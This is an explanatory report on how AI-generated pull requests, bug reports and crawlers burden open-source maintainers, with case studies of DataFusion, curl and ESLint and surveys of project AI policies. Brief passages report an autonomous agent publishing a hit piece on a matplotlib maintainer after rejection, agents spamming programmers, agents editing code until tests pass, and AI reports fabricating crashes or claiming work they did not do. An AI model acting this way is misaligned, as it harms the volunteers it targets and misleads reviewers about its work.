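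AI companies also cost projects money by sending crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, to collect text for their models. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source projects, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a single month and run up more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges. After it blocked AI crawlers, its download bandwidth fell by about 75%. GitHub pays for the servers of projects that keep everything there, so the cost falls mostly on hosts like Read the Docs and on volunteers who run their own machines. In the model, these bills count as a rise in the cost of sharing, and a 10% rise would reduce the number of shared packages by about 9%. Few projects have published their bills, so the cost to a typical one is unknown.

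## What do low-effort AI-generated contributions do to open-source projects?

Almost any popular open-source project can run out of reviewers' time, while lost sales and crawler bills hurt only some. On 3 September 2026, one GitHub account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours on Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. If each needed half an hour of review, they would have taken a maintainer six hours. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some sent more than 500.

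Andrew Lamb, who reviews code for DataFusion, used to feel that the project owed a review to anyone who had learned enough about it to propose a change. Now a short prompt can produce a change, but the reviewer still has to work out whether it solves a real problem. Lamb often sees AI code that is correct but fixes something nobody has complained about, or hides a symptom and leaves the cause. He admits that people make the same mistakes, but they used to make them more slowly without AI.

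### Why people send them

Recruiters look at GitHub profiles, which show how often people contribute and to which projects. Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency" in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*. Neil points out that someone can ask Claude to list interesting projects, find faults in them and submit fixes, without using any of the projects. In one case, an account with almost no activity since late 2018 sent three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. The corrections were right, but Neil decided they had nothing to do with the project and closed all three without comment.

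Lerner and Tirole's theory would roughly predict this. In their account, a contribution impresses employers because it takes skill. If an agent does the work, the contribution takes almost no skill but looks the same on a profile, so people have a reason to send as many as they can until recruiters stop trusting contributions as a sign of skill. Contributors who do their own work would then lose part of their reward.

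It is hard to know how many people submit these contributions to improve their CVs. Afroz and colleagues collected complaints from blogs, a Reddit forum and a mailing list for open-source mentors, and sorted them into themes. Only 19 of about 205 passages concerned incentives such as CVs and bounties, although one commenter worried that some people were building realistic profiles to slip malicious code into projects later. These passages are maintainers' guesses about the motives of people they don't know. Lamb thinks most of these contributors mean well, and notes that a prompt like "find and fix bugs in open source projects" isn't obviously malicious.

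### What changed in 294 projects

Afroz and colleagues also checked the complaints against project records. They took 294 projects from a directory of projects that welcome beginners, each with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub, and collected 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from 2023 to 2025. They removed accounts marked as bots, but the data would still include agents that use a person's account.

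The study treated 2025 as the year AI-assisted contributions became routine. A statistical model (a Bayesian structural time series) estimated each weekly measure's usual level and variation from 2023 and 2024 data, then forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast and what happened.

| 2025 compared with the forecast | Pull requests per week | Share merged |
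|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +520 (+6.80%) | −1.06% |
| Regular contributors | +497 (+6.91%) | −3.45% |
| One-time contributors | +25 (+5.84%) | −18.18% |

The percentages for merge rates are relative. One-time contributors' merge rate was about nine percentage points below the forecast, falling from roughly 50% to 40%.

Regular contributors sent nearly all the extra pull requests. One-time contributors sent only about 25 extra a week, or about one per project every 12 weeks, which doesn't look much like a flood of pull requests from strangers. The more striking change is that maintainers merged fewer of the one-time contributors' pull requests. The forecast implies that these contributors would have sent about 420 a week across all the projects and had about 210 merged. They sent about 447, and maintainers merged roughly 180.

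Lower quality is the obvious explanation for the lower merge rate, but maintainers may also have become more suspicious of unfamiliar contributors and closed more pull requests after a quick look. That would reduce the merge rate even if the work was as good as before. Both probably happened, but the records don't show how much each contributed.

The method has several weaknesses. It has no comparison group, so the estimate includes the effects of everything else that was new in 2025, such as GitHub's general growth. The model also puts the change on 1 January, although people adopted the tools gradually. One large project can also move the total. Kibana, a data dashboard made by Elastic, received an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 equals about a third of the estimated effect, and many of those pull requests probably came from Elastic's own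 engineers.

The merge rates are also inconsistent. Regular and one-time contributors sent all the pull requests, so if their merge rates fell by about three and nine points, the combined rate should have fallen by about three. Afroz and colleagues report a fall of only one. Both groups grew by similar percentages, so a shift towards regular contributors probably doesn't explain the gap. It more likely arose because the model forecast each series separately, which suggests errors of a couple of points. Errors of that size cast doubt on the 1.06% fall in the overall rate, but not on a nine-point fall for one-time contributors.

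Afroz and colleagues checked their method with a placebo test, pretending the change had come in January 2024, and found no effect on pull requests overall. They describe the test only for totals, so it did not cover the 18.18% result.

For issues, the placebo test failed, because the method found significant effects in a year when there should have been none. Issue reports were already changing before 2025. The number of issues in 2025 was 8.12% below the forecast, the opposite of what Afroz and colleagues had expected. Koren and colleagues' model would explain a fall, since people who use a package through an AI have less reason to report bugs in it. After the failed test, though, neither reading has much support. Issues rose sharply again towards the end of 2025, just as the share of issues that projects completed was falling fastest.

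### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

The records above end in December 2025, before most of the growth in agents' pull requests. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, followed the problem to July 2026 by searching 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They searched titles and labels for words such as "slop" and "ai spam", then read all 1,959 matches and discarded 173 false matches.

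That left 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 accounts. The earliest dates from July 2024, and there were never more than five a month until late summer 2025. People opened 62 in January 2026, a peak of 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July, so the monthly count had levelled off by the end of the study.

The median size of these pull requests was 37 changed lines in two files. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 and closed the rest after a median of about six hours. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a study of pull requests from before AI coding tools, in which maintainers merged about 85%.

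Only 13.9% of the authors said at the start that they had used AI, and another 1.6% said so after a maintainer asked. Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions to see why maintainers had rejected the work:

| Maintainer's reason | All projects | Without the two most affected |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
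| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of an open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| No sign of proper testing | 67 | 64 |
| Fix was wrong | 64 | 56 |

A pull request could have several reasons for rejection. Raskin and colleagues write that maintainers gave no reason in most cases, but by their own count this happened in about a quarter. They think fatigue may explain the silence, though some projects may also have a policy of not replying. The 117 pull requests that only looked AI-generated are a weakness of the data, because inexperienced people could have written some of them. Only 4.1% of contributors protested, which suggests that maintainers rarely mistake a person's work for AI output, although a discouraged beginner might leave without protesting.

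The 1,786 pull requests marked this way came from 76 projects, fewer than 1% of those studied, and half of the 76 had fewer than five. Two projects received about 42% of the total. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line tools, had 291 from 256 different accounts.

The true number must be higher, because the count excludes bad pull requests that maintainers close without labelling them. Some of the rise after mid-2025 may come from wider use of the word "slop". The study is better evidence of what maintainers object to than of how common it is.

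*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. They estimated that about one in four pull requests was low quality or AI-generated, and people running projects with more than 50 contributors put the share at close to a third. That category includes good code written with an agent, and agents drafted more than 40% of all GitHub pull requests in September, so the survey doesn't measure what share wasted reviewers' time. People fed up with slop were also probably more likely to respond.

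The comparison between large and small projects is more useful, since everyone answered the same questions. Large projects had more slop, their submissions grew faster and their maintainers complained more about slow reviews, even though they have more people to share the work. Large projects may attract more slop partly because contributing to a well-known project looks better on a CV. A hobbyist's library with 50 stars probably gets much less, but all the projects in the two studies were popular, so there are no figures for projects that small.

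AI can also speed up reviewing. Three in four maintainers in the survey used it to help vet contributions, and users thought it cut their review time by more than 40%. If they are right, they could review two-thirds more submissions in the same time, but METR's first trial showed that people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them.

### DataFusion's queue

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. If the backlog took ten weeks to grow by 200, reviewers were falling behind by only 20 pull requests a week. A backlog keeps growing as long as new pull requests outnumber reviewed ones, even slightly.

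DataFusion's automatic tests also slowed down. Its parent organisation, the Apache Software Foundation, used to have enough computing time on GitHub, but on some days in the autumn, tests waited more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved the tests to each contributor's own GitHub allowance, and the wait went back to minutes.

The maintainers then tried to shift more of the effort to contributors. Outsiders may now have only three finished pull requests open at a time, so they have to choose the ones that matter most to them. The project asks agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight. Maintainers also use a script to find very prolific contributors, and quickly close their pull requests if these contributors leave review comments unanswered or just paste in an agent's reply.

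Lamb also asks for changes much more often. After he asked one author to read the AI's long comments and put them in plain words, a change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another went from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191. In these cases review produced useful changes, but it took a maintainer several rounds. In another case, different authors kept sending patches for particular queries, and each patch made other queries return wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began designing a general solution.

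DataFusion changed several things at once, so it isn't possible to tell which helped. On 1 December, Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and that he did not expect this to change. He also warns that some maintainers now approve code mainly because an agent approved it, and says this has made the code worse.

### From false reports to too many real ones at curl

The best-documented case is curl, the file-transfer tool that Daniel Stenberg leads, because he has written about AI's effect on it since January 2024. Its problems with AI-generated contributions came mostly from security reports. From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for finding security flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to the Linux news site LWN.

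The curl project's bug bounty worked well for years, uncovering 81 genuine vulnerabilities and paying more than $90,000 in rewards (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). Some people had always run a simple scanner over the code and submitted the output in the hope of a few dollars, but Stenberg writes in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that these reports had never been a big problem. Language models made bad reports look convincing. In a talk on high-volume AI reports (2026), Stenberg examines one that described a faulty function, a debugging session and a crash, all of which the AI had made up.

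In May 2025 Stenberg announced that anyone submitting a report to curl would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the project would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. In a post that Willison quotes, he wrote that the project was "effectively being DDoSed", comparing the reports to an attack that floods a website with traffic. He added that curl had not yet received one valid report made with AI help. According to LWN's account of a later talk, the measures failed because people stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports, and anyone he banned could open a new account the next day.

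By July 2025, about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total, and some members had only three hours a week for curl. At a rate of 5%, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability, compared with 9 to 72 hours earlier, when about one report in six was valid.

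About two months later, the same project received some of its most useful reports ever, also from AI. The security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a long list of possible faults he had found with AI-assisted tools. Willison quotes Stenberg's reaction in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*: "Actually truly awesome findings." The project merged about 50 fixes from the list, according to Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025). Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 17 October 2025 that two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had reported 809 possible issues in total, of which about 15% were real problems that the project fixed.

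About 85% of that list led to no fix, but Stenberg was still delighted, probably because someone who knew what he was doing had presented the findings as things to check, most of them small. Bounty hunters instead sent separate security reports, often claiming the problems were critical, and several people had to treat each report as urgent.

For a while, curl received both good and bad AI-assisted reports. In one week of December 2025, two of its six reports were clearly slop, but AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication (Stenberg, email of 13 December 2025). The project still closed its bug bounty, with 31 January as the last day. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called the closure an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project also moved its reports from HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, to GitHub, but decided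 this was a mistake and moved back in March.

After that, low-effort AI-generated reports almost stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, as high a share as before AI, and that a much larger share of the rest identified real bugs. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

Better models are a more likely cause of most of the improvement than the end of the bounty. When someone online asked what the project had done, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The bounty had in fact ended only weeks earlier, and removing the money that had attracted opportunists may have helped. But that can't account for the rise in good reports, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

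The better reports made more work than made-up ones because real bugs also had to be fixed and disclosed. By May 2026 curl was getting more than one such report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). He spent almost all his working time checking claims, writing fixes, tracing when each bug had appeared and drafting public advisories. According to his slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, but fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick.

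For part of October, curl received about ten vulnerability reports a day. Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers were overloaded, and from 26 October curl asked people to report minor and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this will give attackers slightly more time to exploit some of these flaws. He rejected suggestions to ignore AI-made reports, because they describe real problems. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) no longer calls them slop, though he finds them far too long. He says AI was involved in every one of the hundreds of reports that arrived over the previous few months.

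A batch from Anthropic shows what the reports are like now. The company, which offers free security scans to important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email in November. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. Following the advice in the last one would have created the flaw it warned about.

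Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, but most were problems no user had run into. Models try strange combinations of options that people would hardly ever use. Fixing these bugs still improves curl, but it takes time from work that users would notice, and two weeks later 11 of them were still open. Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Anthropic sent 25 more reports in the first week of December, and the team put them off until after its next release.

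AI has found serious problems as well as trivial ones, including a recent high-severity flaw that Anthropic reported. Curl also has more contributors than ever. Stenberg wrote in an email of 21 November 2026 that the project had merged code from more than 200 people that year, and that five of the 14 authors with at least ten commits were newcomers. He thinks the public reports gave people something to work on. In an email of 5 December, he wrote that many of the newcomers are clearly using AI for the help and confidence they need.

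The one-time contributors in Afroz and colleagues' data had nearly the opposite experience, perhaps because the tools changed between 2025 and 2026 or because the projects differ. Quality at curl still varies. In October, Stenberg suspected that some contributors pasted in an agent's explanation because they did not understand their own change, and the project limited everyone to two open pull requests. Stenberg has time to look after promising newcomers because he has paying customers and works on curl full time, but most hobby projects have no paying customers.

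Smaller projects have less capacity to absorb extra reports. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some now get hundreds at once. He suggests that each report takes two to eight hours. At that rate, a volunteer with five spare hours a week would need between 40 weeks and about three years to get through 100 reports.

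### Agents without a person behind them

Some contributions now come from AI agents that run with very little supervision. In February 2026, one published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, after he closed its pull request. The timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great* lists his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The timeline also records that on Christmas Day 2025, autonomous agents performing "random acts of kindness" spammed well-known programmers, including Python's creator, Guido van Rossum.

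The matplotlib attack is one incident, and there is no sign that such attacks are common. A few human contributors in Raskin and colleagues' data also lashed out at maintainers after rejection, but unlike the agent, people who do this under their own names risk their reputations. Maintainers who expect a hostile response may decide it is safer to close pull requests without explanation, which would also leave honest beginners without feedback.

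### Burnout

Maintainers often say that their work has become less enjoyable as well as more time-consuming. Lamb found it "deeply demotivating" to be unable to give every contributor a proper review, and began to question the future of open-source work. In the mentors' emails that Afroz and colleagues read, one mentor who used to enjoy reviewing beginners' work now felt that mentors were checking robots' code for free. Another said that several Python community groups were taking the year off because of burnout.

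Stenberg's case shows that good contributions can be as tiring as bad ones. He has long worked about 50 hours a week on curl, which he calls both his job and his hobby. In May 2026 he wrote that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours, and that he might have to cut them. He said he could ignore the reports but felt responsible for software that runs on billions of devices.

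False reports do a different kind of harm to people who work alone. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, quotes Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation. He worries that maintainers who don't know AI-generated reports are common will waste a lot of time on a fake one before they realise. Larson thinks the surest way to burn people out is for them to volunteer their time on work they don't love and get no result.

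In the Linux Foundation survey, burnout was the main worry about AI-assisted work on large projects, while code quality was still the main worry on smaller ones. This supports the individual accounts, but none of these sources shows how many maintainers have quit. Open source had a burnout problem before AI, so any count would need to be compared with earlier years. Most of the people quoted here still maintain something, and those who gave up in 2025 were less likely to write a blog post or answer a survey about it.

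## How do communities decide which AI-assisted work to accept, and what does that do to newcomers?

Few popular open-source projects have a written rule about AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the contribution guidelines of 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI rules in 118 of them. Maintainers don't need a rule to close a pull request, but a written one saves them from arguing each case, and contributors can read it before they start.

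Of the 118 policies Hora and Robbes examined, 60 welcome AI help, 32 permit it and 26 discourage it. Across all 118, 60 require contributors to disclose AI use and 88 require a person to oversee the work. The categories are loose. Among the projects that discourage AI help, the maintainers of PostgREST, a tool for turning a database into a web service, forbid AI-made contributions outright, while those of the social network Mastodon "generally do not encourage" them. Hora and Robbes count Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, among the projects that require disclosure, although its policy only encourages it.

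Yang and colleagues sorted 67 projects and organisations by the reasoning behind their rules on AI-assisted work, as of February 2026. Forty accepted such work on special conditions, 14 refused it, and 13, including curl, applied the same quality standards whatever tool a contributor had used. They found 30 of the 67 by following links from other projects' policies, so the sample probably overrepresents communities that had argued about AI at length.

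*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era* (Chiang, 2026) cites a more recent count from a website that tracks the AI policies of popular projects and important infrastructure. On 20 November the site listed 221 projects, of which 24 (11%) banned AI-generated contributions. Most projects with a policy accept AI help on conditions.

### Bans

In February 2026 the developers of NetBSD, a free operating system, presumed that any code from a language model was "tainted" and required written approval from the core team before anyone could add it. The maintainers of QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer run software made for another, declined all AI-generated contributions because, they argued, the copyright status of a model's output is legally unsettled. A model can reproduce code it learned from, and if that code came with terms the project can't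 meet, the project would be distributing it without permission. The contributor and the reviewer might both fail to recognise the copied code.

Other maintainers restrict AI-generated work for reasons unrelated to the law. The maintainers of Immich, a photo-storage program that people run on their own servers, ask contributors not to open generated pull requests because the code takes too much back-and-forth. The developers of the programming language Zig, which has a strict no-AI policy, moved the project from GitHub to a rival host, Codeberg. They expected fewer people to break the rule there because GitHub promotes its AI tools so heavily. They had complained that GitHub's AI issue writer turned a user's simple bug description into several paragraphs with false information added.

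The reason for a ban affects what could end it. Immich's maintainers might lift theirs if models wrote code that needed fewer corrections, but better code wouldn't settle the legal question behind QEMU's ban. It also wouldn't persuade the maintainer of copyparty, a file server described in its policy as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software".

In August 2026, the code-hosting site SourceHut announced a site-wide ban, and since 10 September its terms have prohibited new projects with "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs". The staff say their main reasons are political and ethical, above all the effect of AI's electricity demand on the climate. They also object that AI companies take open-source code without regard to its licences, and say that people who vibe-code projects use a lot of the site's computing time and often abandon the work. They accept,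 however, that the models find real bugs.

SourceHut lets existing projects stay if their developers stop using AI. Developers who want to keep using it must move their projects elsewhere, but there is no fixed deadline. Users may still ask a model questions or have it check their work, provided they write the code themselves. They may also host copies of outside projects with looser rules, such as Linux. SourceHut's staff won't run AI detectors. They rely on users' honesty, as they do when users ask for financial help, but will suspend anyone they find has lied. They also promise to act against users who harass people for having used AI.

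SourceHut's staff are realistic about enforcement, because a reviewer can often spot careless output but nobody can reliably tell whether a competent ten-line fix came from an agent. Yang and colleagues studied the text of the policies, not how maintainers apply them, so there is no figure for how much AI code enters projects that forbid it. A ban lets maintainers reject obvious slop without a debate, but among people whose AI use isn't obvious, it mainly keeps out honest contributors.

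### Disclosure, and what it costs to be honest

Ghostty contributors who use AI must name the tool, say how much of the work it did, and be able to explain their changes without its help. Afroz and colleagues describe similar rules for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. AI-assisted contributions carry an "Assisted-by" tag, and a person must sign off on them and take legal responsibility.

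Maintainers want contributors to disclose AI use mostly so that they know how closely to review the work. The maintainers of Spec Kit, a GitHub project, write that without disclosure they struggle "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". But many policies are vague about when disclosure is required. Hora and Robbes found rules that covered "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" use, which one person might take to include a single generated function and another might not. PicoClaw's maintainers are more precise and ask contributors to choose between fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated and mostly human-written. The team behind the database ClickHouse doesn't require disclosure because they consider AI an ordinary tool, like a keyboard.

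ClickHouse's position will probably become more common. If almost every contributor uses AI, a reviewer learns very little from knowing that one of them did, and more from knowing whether that person has tested the change.

Nobody has measured how many people comply with disclosure rules. Few contributors disclosed AI use in the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected, but that collection would leave out people who disclosed it and did good work.

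ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, shows how disclosure can fail. From 2022 the project paid outsiders for useful contributions, including documentation and help for other users, from a pool of $1,000 a month at first and later 10% of its monthly income. According to ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026), the project paid out $51,180 in total. It paid $24,680 in 2025, nearly as much as in the previous three years together.

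ESLint's team decided not to pay for AI-generated work, since the pool was meant to reward people for learning how ESLint worked. It asked contributors to disclose AI use. Not everyone did, so the team began investigating, which became harder as the models improved. Volunteers whom ESLint's creator, Nicholas Zakas, calls "AI monitors" then joined in. They commented on pull requests, searched the monthly payment reports for suspects and privately warned Zakas about particular accounts. On 13 November 2026 he ended the pool. Zakas writes that everyone was tired of trying to work out who had used AI, and that the cost wasn't the problem. Some of the increase in payments in 2025 may have gone to people who had hidden their use of AI.

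ESLint's *AI Usage Policy*, as it stood in May 2026, gave contributors good reason to hide heavy use of AI. Contributors who disclosed that AI had done most of the work were not paid, and the team would consider their pull requests only if it had already accepted the issue. If they didn't disclose it and the team noticed, they risked having the pull request closed, and being blocked after repeated offences.

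Most first-time contributors hadn't heard of the pool before they took part, so ending it probably won't discourage many people from making a first pull request. But Zakas says the pool brought people back and introduced the project to many future team members, so ending it may discourage contributors from making a second one.

### Labels on hobby forums

On hobby forums, people mostly share finished programs, and readers want to know whether a program is safe and worth installing. On 7 July 2026, curbstickle announced rules for a self-hosting forum on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Self-hosting is the hobby of running one's own online services. Anyone promoting a project on the forum has to label it "Code By Human" or "AI Project". The developer of an AI project must also list which parts of the work involved AI, such as design, testing or documentation, and rate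 how much of each part it did, from "Hint", where AI made a suggestion and a person did the task, to "Generated", where the person only wrote the prompt. The moderators remove posts that lack this information.

They also remove low-effort comments about AI use from labelled posts, so people who disclose get some protection from abuse, whereas at ESLint disclosing lost people money. This is a better incentive to disclose, but a developer could still falsely claim to have written everything by hand, since "Code By Human" requires no evidence.

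Users of NixOS, a version of Linux, discussed a similar rule in the forum thread *Policy on vibe coded nix tools?*. The person who started the thread kept getting excited about new tools, then reading the code and finding security problems that the developers hadn't bothered to understand. They wanted a rule against posting such projects so they wouldn't have to shame anyone individually. Several people preferred labels, which NixOS's steering committee had also discussed. A participant who had handled many pull requests over the years thought a ban was unenforceable and pointed out that many popular Nix tools were badly written long before AI.

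One participant has Long COVID and can program for only a few hours before brain fog sets in. They use those hours to set strict quality checks, then let a model work while they rest. They wanted to contribute a project but were reluctant because of the hostility to AI. Labeling AI-assisted work would not help them much if readers used the label as a reason not to look at the code.

Another participant predicted that beginners would hide their AI use, that people would mistake ordinary errors for slop, and that experienced users would stop giving advice because they couldn't tell who had written the code. ESLint's AI monitors suggest that the worry about suspicion is reasonable.

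### Limits on how many, and from whom

GitHub lets maintainers restrict contributions without judging whether AI was involved. Since February 2026, they have been able to turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, who have permission to change the project's code (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Turning pull requests off also hides all the old ones, so newcomers can no longer learn from past reviews.

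In June, GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests users without write access can have open at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. The cap can be anything from 1 to 1,000, according to *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (Choinière, 2026), a message to the team behind the mapping software GRASS. Choinière exempted nobody, so that the cap would apply even to an attacker who took over a regular contributor's account. Chiang reports that since 29 June maintainers have been able to let only collaborators open issues, and that since 28 October they have been able to automatically exempt accounts that are old enough or have already had work merged.

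In *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, GitHub quotes maintainers who like its cap on pull requests. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says enthusiastic users were already sending too many near-identical pull requests before AI. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building agents, says his team wants to review pull requests again. GitHub picked these comments to promote the feature in the month it launched, so they are weak evidence of how well it works.

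A cap on each account's pull requests works against people who send many to one project. When one account opened 12 pull requests on DataFusion in under three hours, a cap of three would have held back nine. But the 291 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found marked as slop at Click came from 256 accounts, so even a cap of one would have stopped at most 35 (12%). GitHub acknowledges that a cap does nothing about someone who sends pull requests to hundreds of projects, and is considering controls that work across projects.

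The maintainers of tldraw, a drawing tool, automatically close every pull request from an outsider. They called this "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions". GitHub has since added the cap, but tldraw still refused outside pull requests in September, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026).

Mitchell Hashimoto, Ghostty's creator, also started Vouch, a system that lets projects require newcomers to get an endorsement before taking part in some areas. Several projects can use it to form a shared network of trust.

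Chiang thinks these limits reduce the volume of submissions but warns against treating them as security measures. The people who attacked the compression software xz and those behind the Shai-Hulud worm released malicious code from accounts that other developers already trusted, so requiring an endorsement or a record of merged work wouldn't have stopped them.

### What insiders would adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and drew up a list of 11 measures against low-quality AI contributions. They then asked 229 people who work on open source how likely they were to adopt each one in their own projects.

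| Measure | Effort for the project | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated checks | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious red flags unreviewed | Low | 71% |
| Proof that contributors understand their change | Medium | 67% |
| Disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Questions about intent or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| An AI policy suited to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
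| Flags for signs of risk, such as new accounts | Medium | 58% |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judging the plan before the code | High | 43% |
| Verified identity or a member's endorsement | High | 39% |
| Sharing the sorting of submissions among more people | High | 34% |

Every high-effort measure got less than half, and all the others got more. This isn't surprising, since overworked maintainers have little time to build something new.

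Automated checks are the most popular measure and one of the easiest on newcomers, because they apply the same rules to everyone and give feedback without taking up a reviewer's time. But a coding agent can run the same tests and keep editing until they pass. The developers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, described receiving AI-assisted work that looked very neat but "did nothing it said it did".

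Asking contributors to show that they understand their changes can save maintainers a lot of reviewing. Suppose ten strangers each send a pull request that takes half an hour to review, or five hours for all ten. The maintainer first asks each of them what caused the bug and how they tested the fix, and spends three minutes on each reply. If only four answer sensibly and she reviews only those, she spends two and a half hours instead of five. A beginner who wrote the fix can answer in a few minutes. However, an agent can supply answers for someone who didn't write it, so Afroz and colleagues recommend watching how contributors respond throughout a review instead of relying on one explanation.

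The researchers recruited respondents through professional contacts and from the maintainers and contributors of the projects they had studied. More than 60% had 5 to 20 years' experience. People who had tried to contribute and given up were unlikely to be in the sample, so the survey shows what insiders would impose but not whether newcomers would put up with it.

### Who the rules keep out

The man who spent an evening fixing the accented folder names is the kind of contributor most projects want. The table compares a hypothetical version of him who had joined GitHub that week with someone who uses an old account to send agent-written fixes to 20 projects and never mentions AI.

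| Rule | New contributor with his own fix | Old account sending agents' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| AI ban or disclosure | Unaffected | Stays quiet and gets through |
| Explain the change | A few minutes' work | Asks the agent for an explanation |
| Cap of three open pull requests | Unaffected | Can have 60 open at once |
| Closer checks on new accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Endorsement by a member | Has to find someone willing | Has to find someone willing |
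| No pull requests from outsiders | Kept out | Kept out |

Rules about who a newcomer is can shut him out, while rules about the work itself burden him very little. Account age is a particularly poor test. The account that sent Neil's project three spelling corrections had been almost idle since 2018, so it would have passed, but Hacker News's limit on new accounts blocked someone who had worked on a project for almost a year. Maintainers already judge people this way informally. In Raskin and colleagues' study, some gave the author's profile as a reason for rejecting a pull request.

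Afroz and colleagues argue that projects can close themselves off without noticing the damage. Contributors take years to become maintainers, so a project can look healthy long after it has stopped attracting successors. Steve Ruiz of tldraw told the trade publication LeadDev that he thinks most AI slop pull requests came from misguided students. If so, some of the people a closed project turns away could have become good contributors with a little help. Projects were already struggling to find senior maintainers before AI, according to the LeadDev article.

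But leaving a project completely open can also hurt beginners. In the mentors' emails, Afroz and colleagues found a complaint that contributors using AI were monopolising the simplest "good first issues". A beginner's pull request also waits longer in a crowded queue. A cap on open pull requests probably helps genuine newcomers, because they rarely have more than one or two open.

There is no good evidence yet on whether stricter rules reduce the number of people who stay. To find out, researchers would need to compare projects that tightened their rules with similar ones that didn't, over several years. Most of GitHub's new settings came after the 2025 fall in merge rates for one-time contributors, so they can't explain it. The curl project is one encouraging case. It applies the same standards with or without AI and is still gaining contributors, though it has the advantage of a full-time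 maintainer.

Restricting issues to collaborators could do more harm than restricting pull requests. Chiang points out that issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report problems. Some of those people later write fixes. Projects also already risk hearing from fewer users when people work through an AI.

### Letting maintainers run the agents

If an outsider's contribution is just an agent's answer to a prompt, the maintainers could run the agent themselves. Lars Grammel, an engineer at the web-hosting company Vercel, argues that maintainers can learn over time which kinds of bugs their own agent fixes reliably. They don't know how a stranger's agent was set up, so they have to check its work more carefully.

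Vercel's AI SDK, an open-source toolkit for developers, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026. The company set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them, with a person making the final decision. Four weeks later, according to Vercel, the agents wrote 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closed 70% to 80% of issues, though an agent can close an issue without solving the user's problem.

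The web framework Astro guards against that by having its agents reproduce a reported bug, suggest a fix and ask the person who reported it to check that it works before a maintainer looks. Fred Schott, Astro's creator, told MacManus that for five years issues had arrived faster than the team could handle them, and that this changed within six months.

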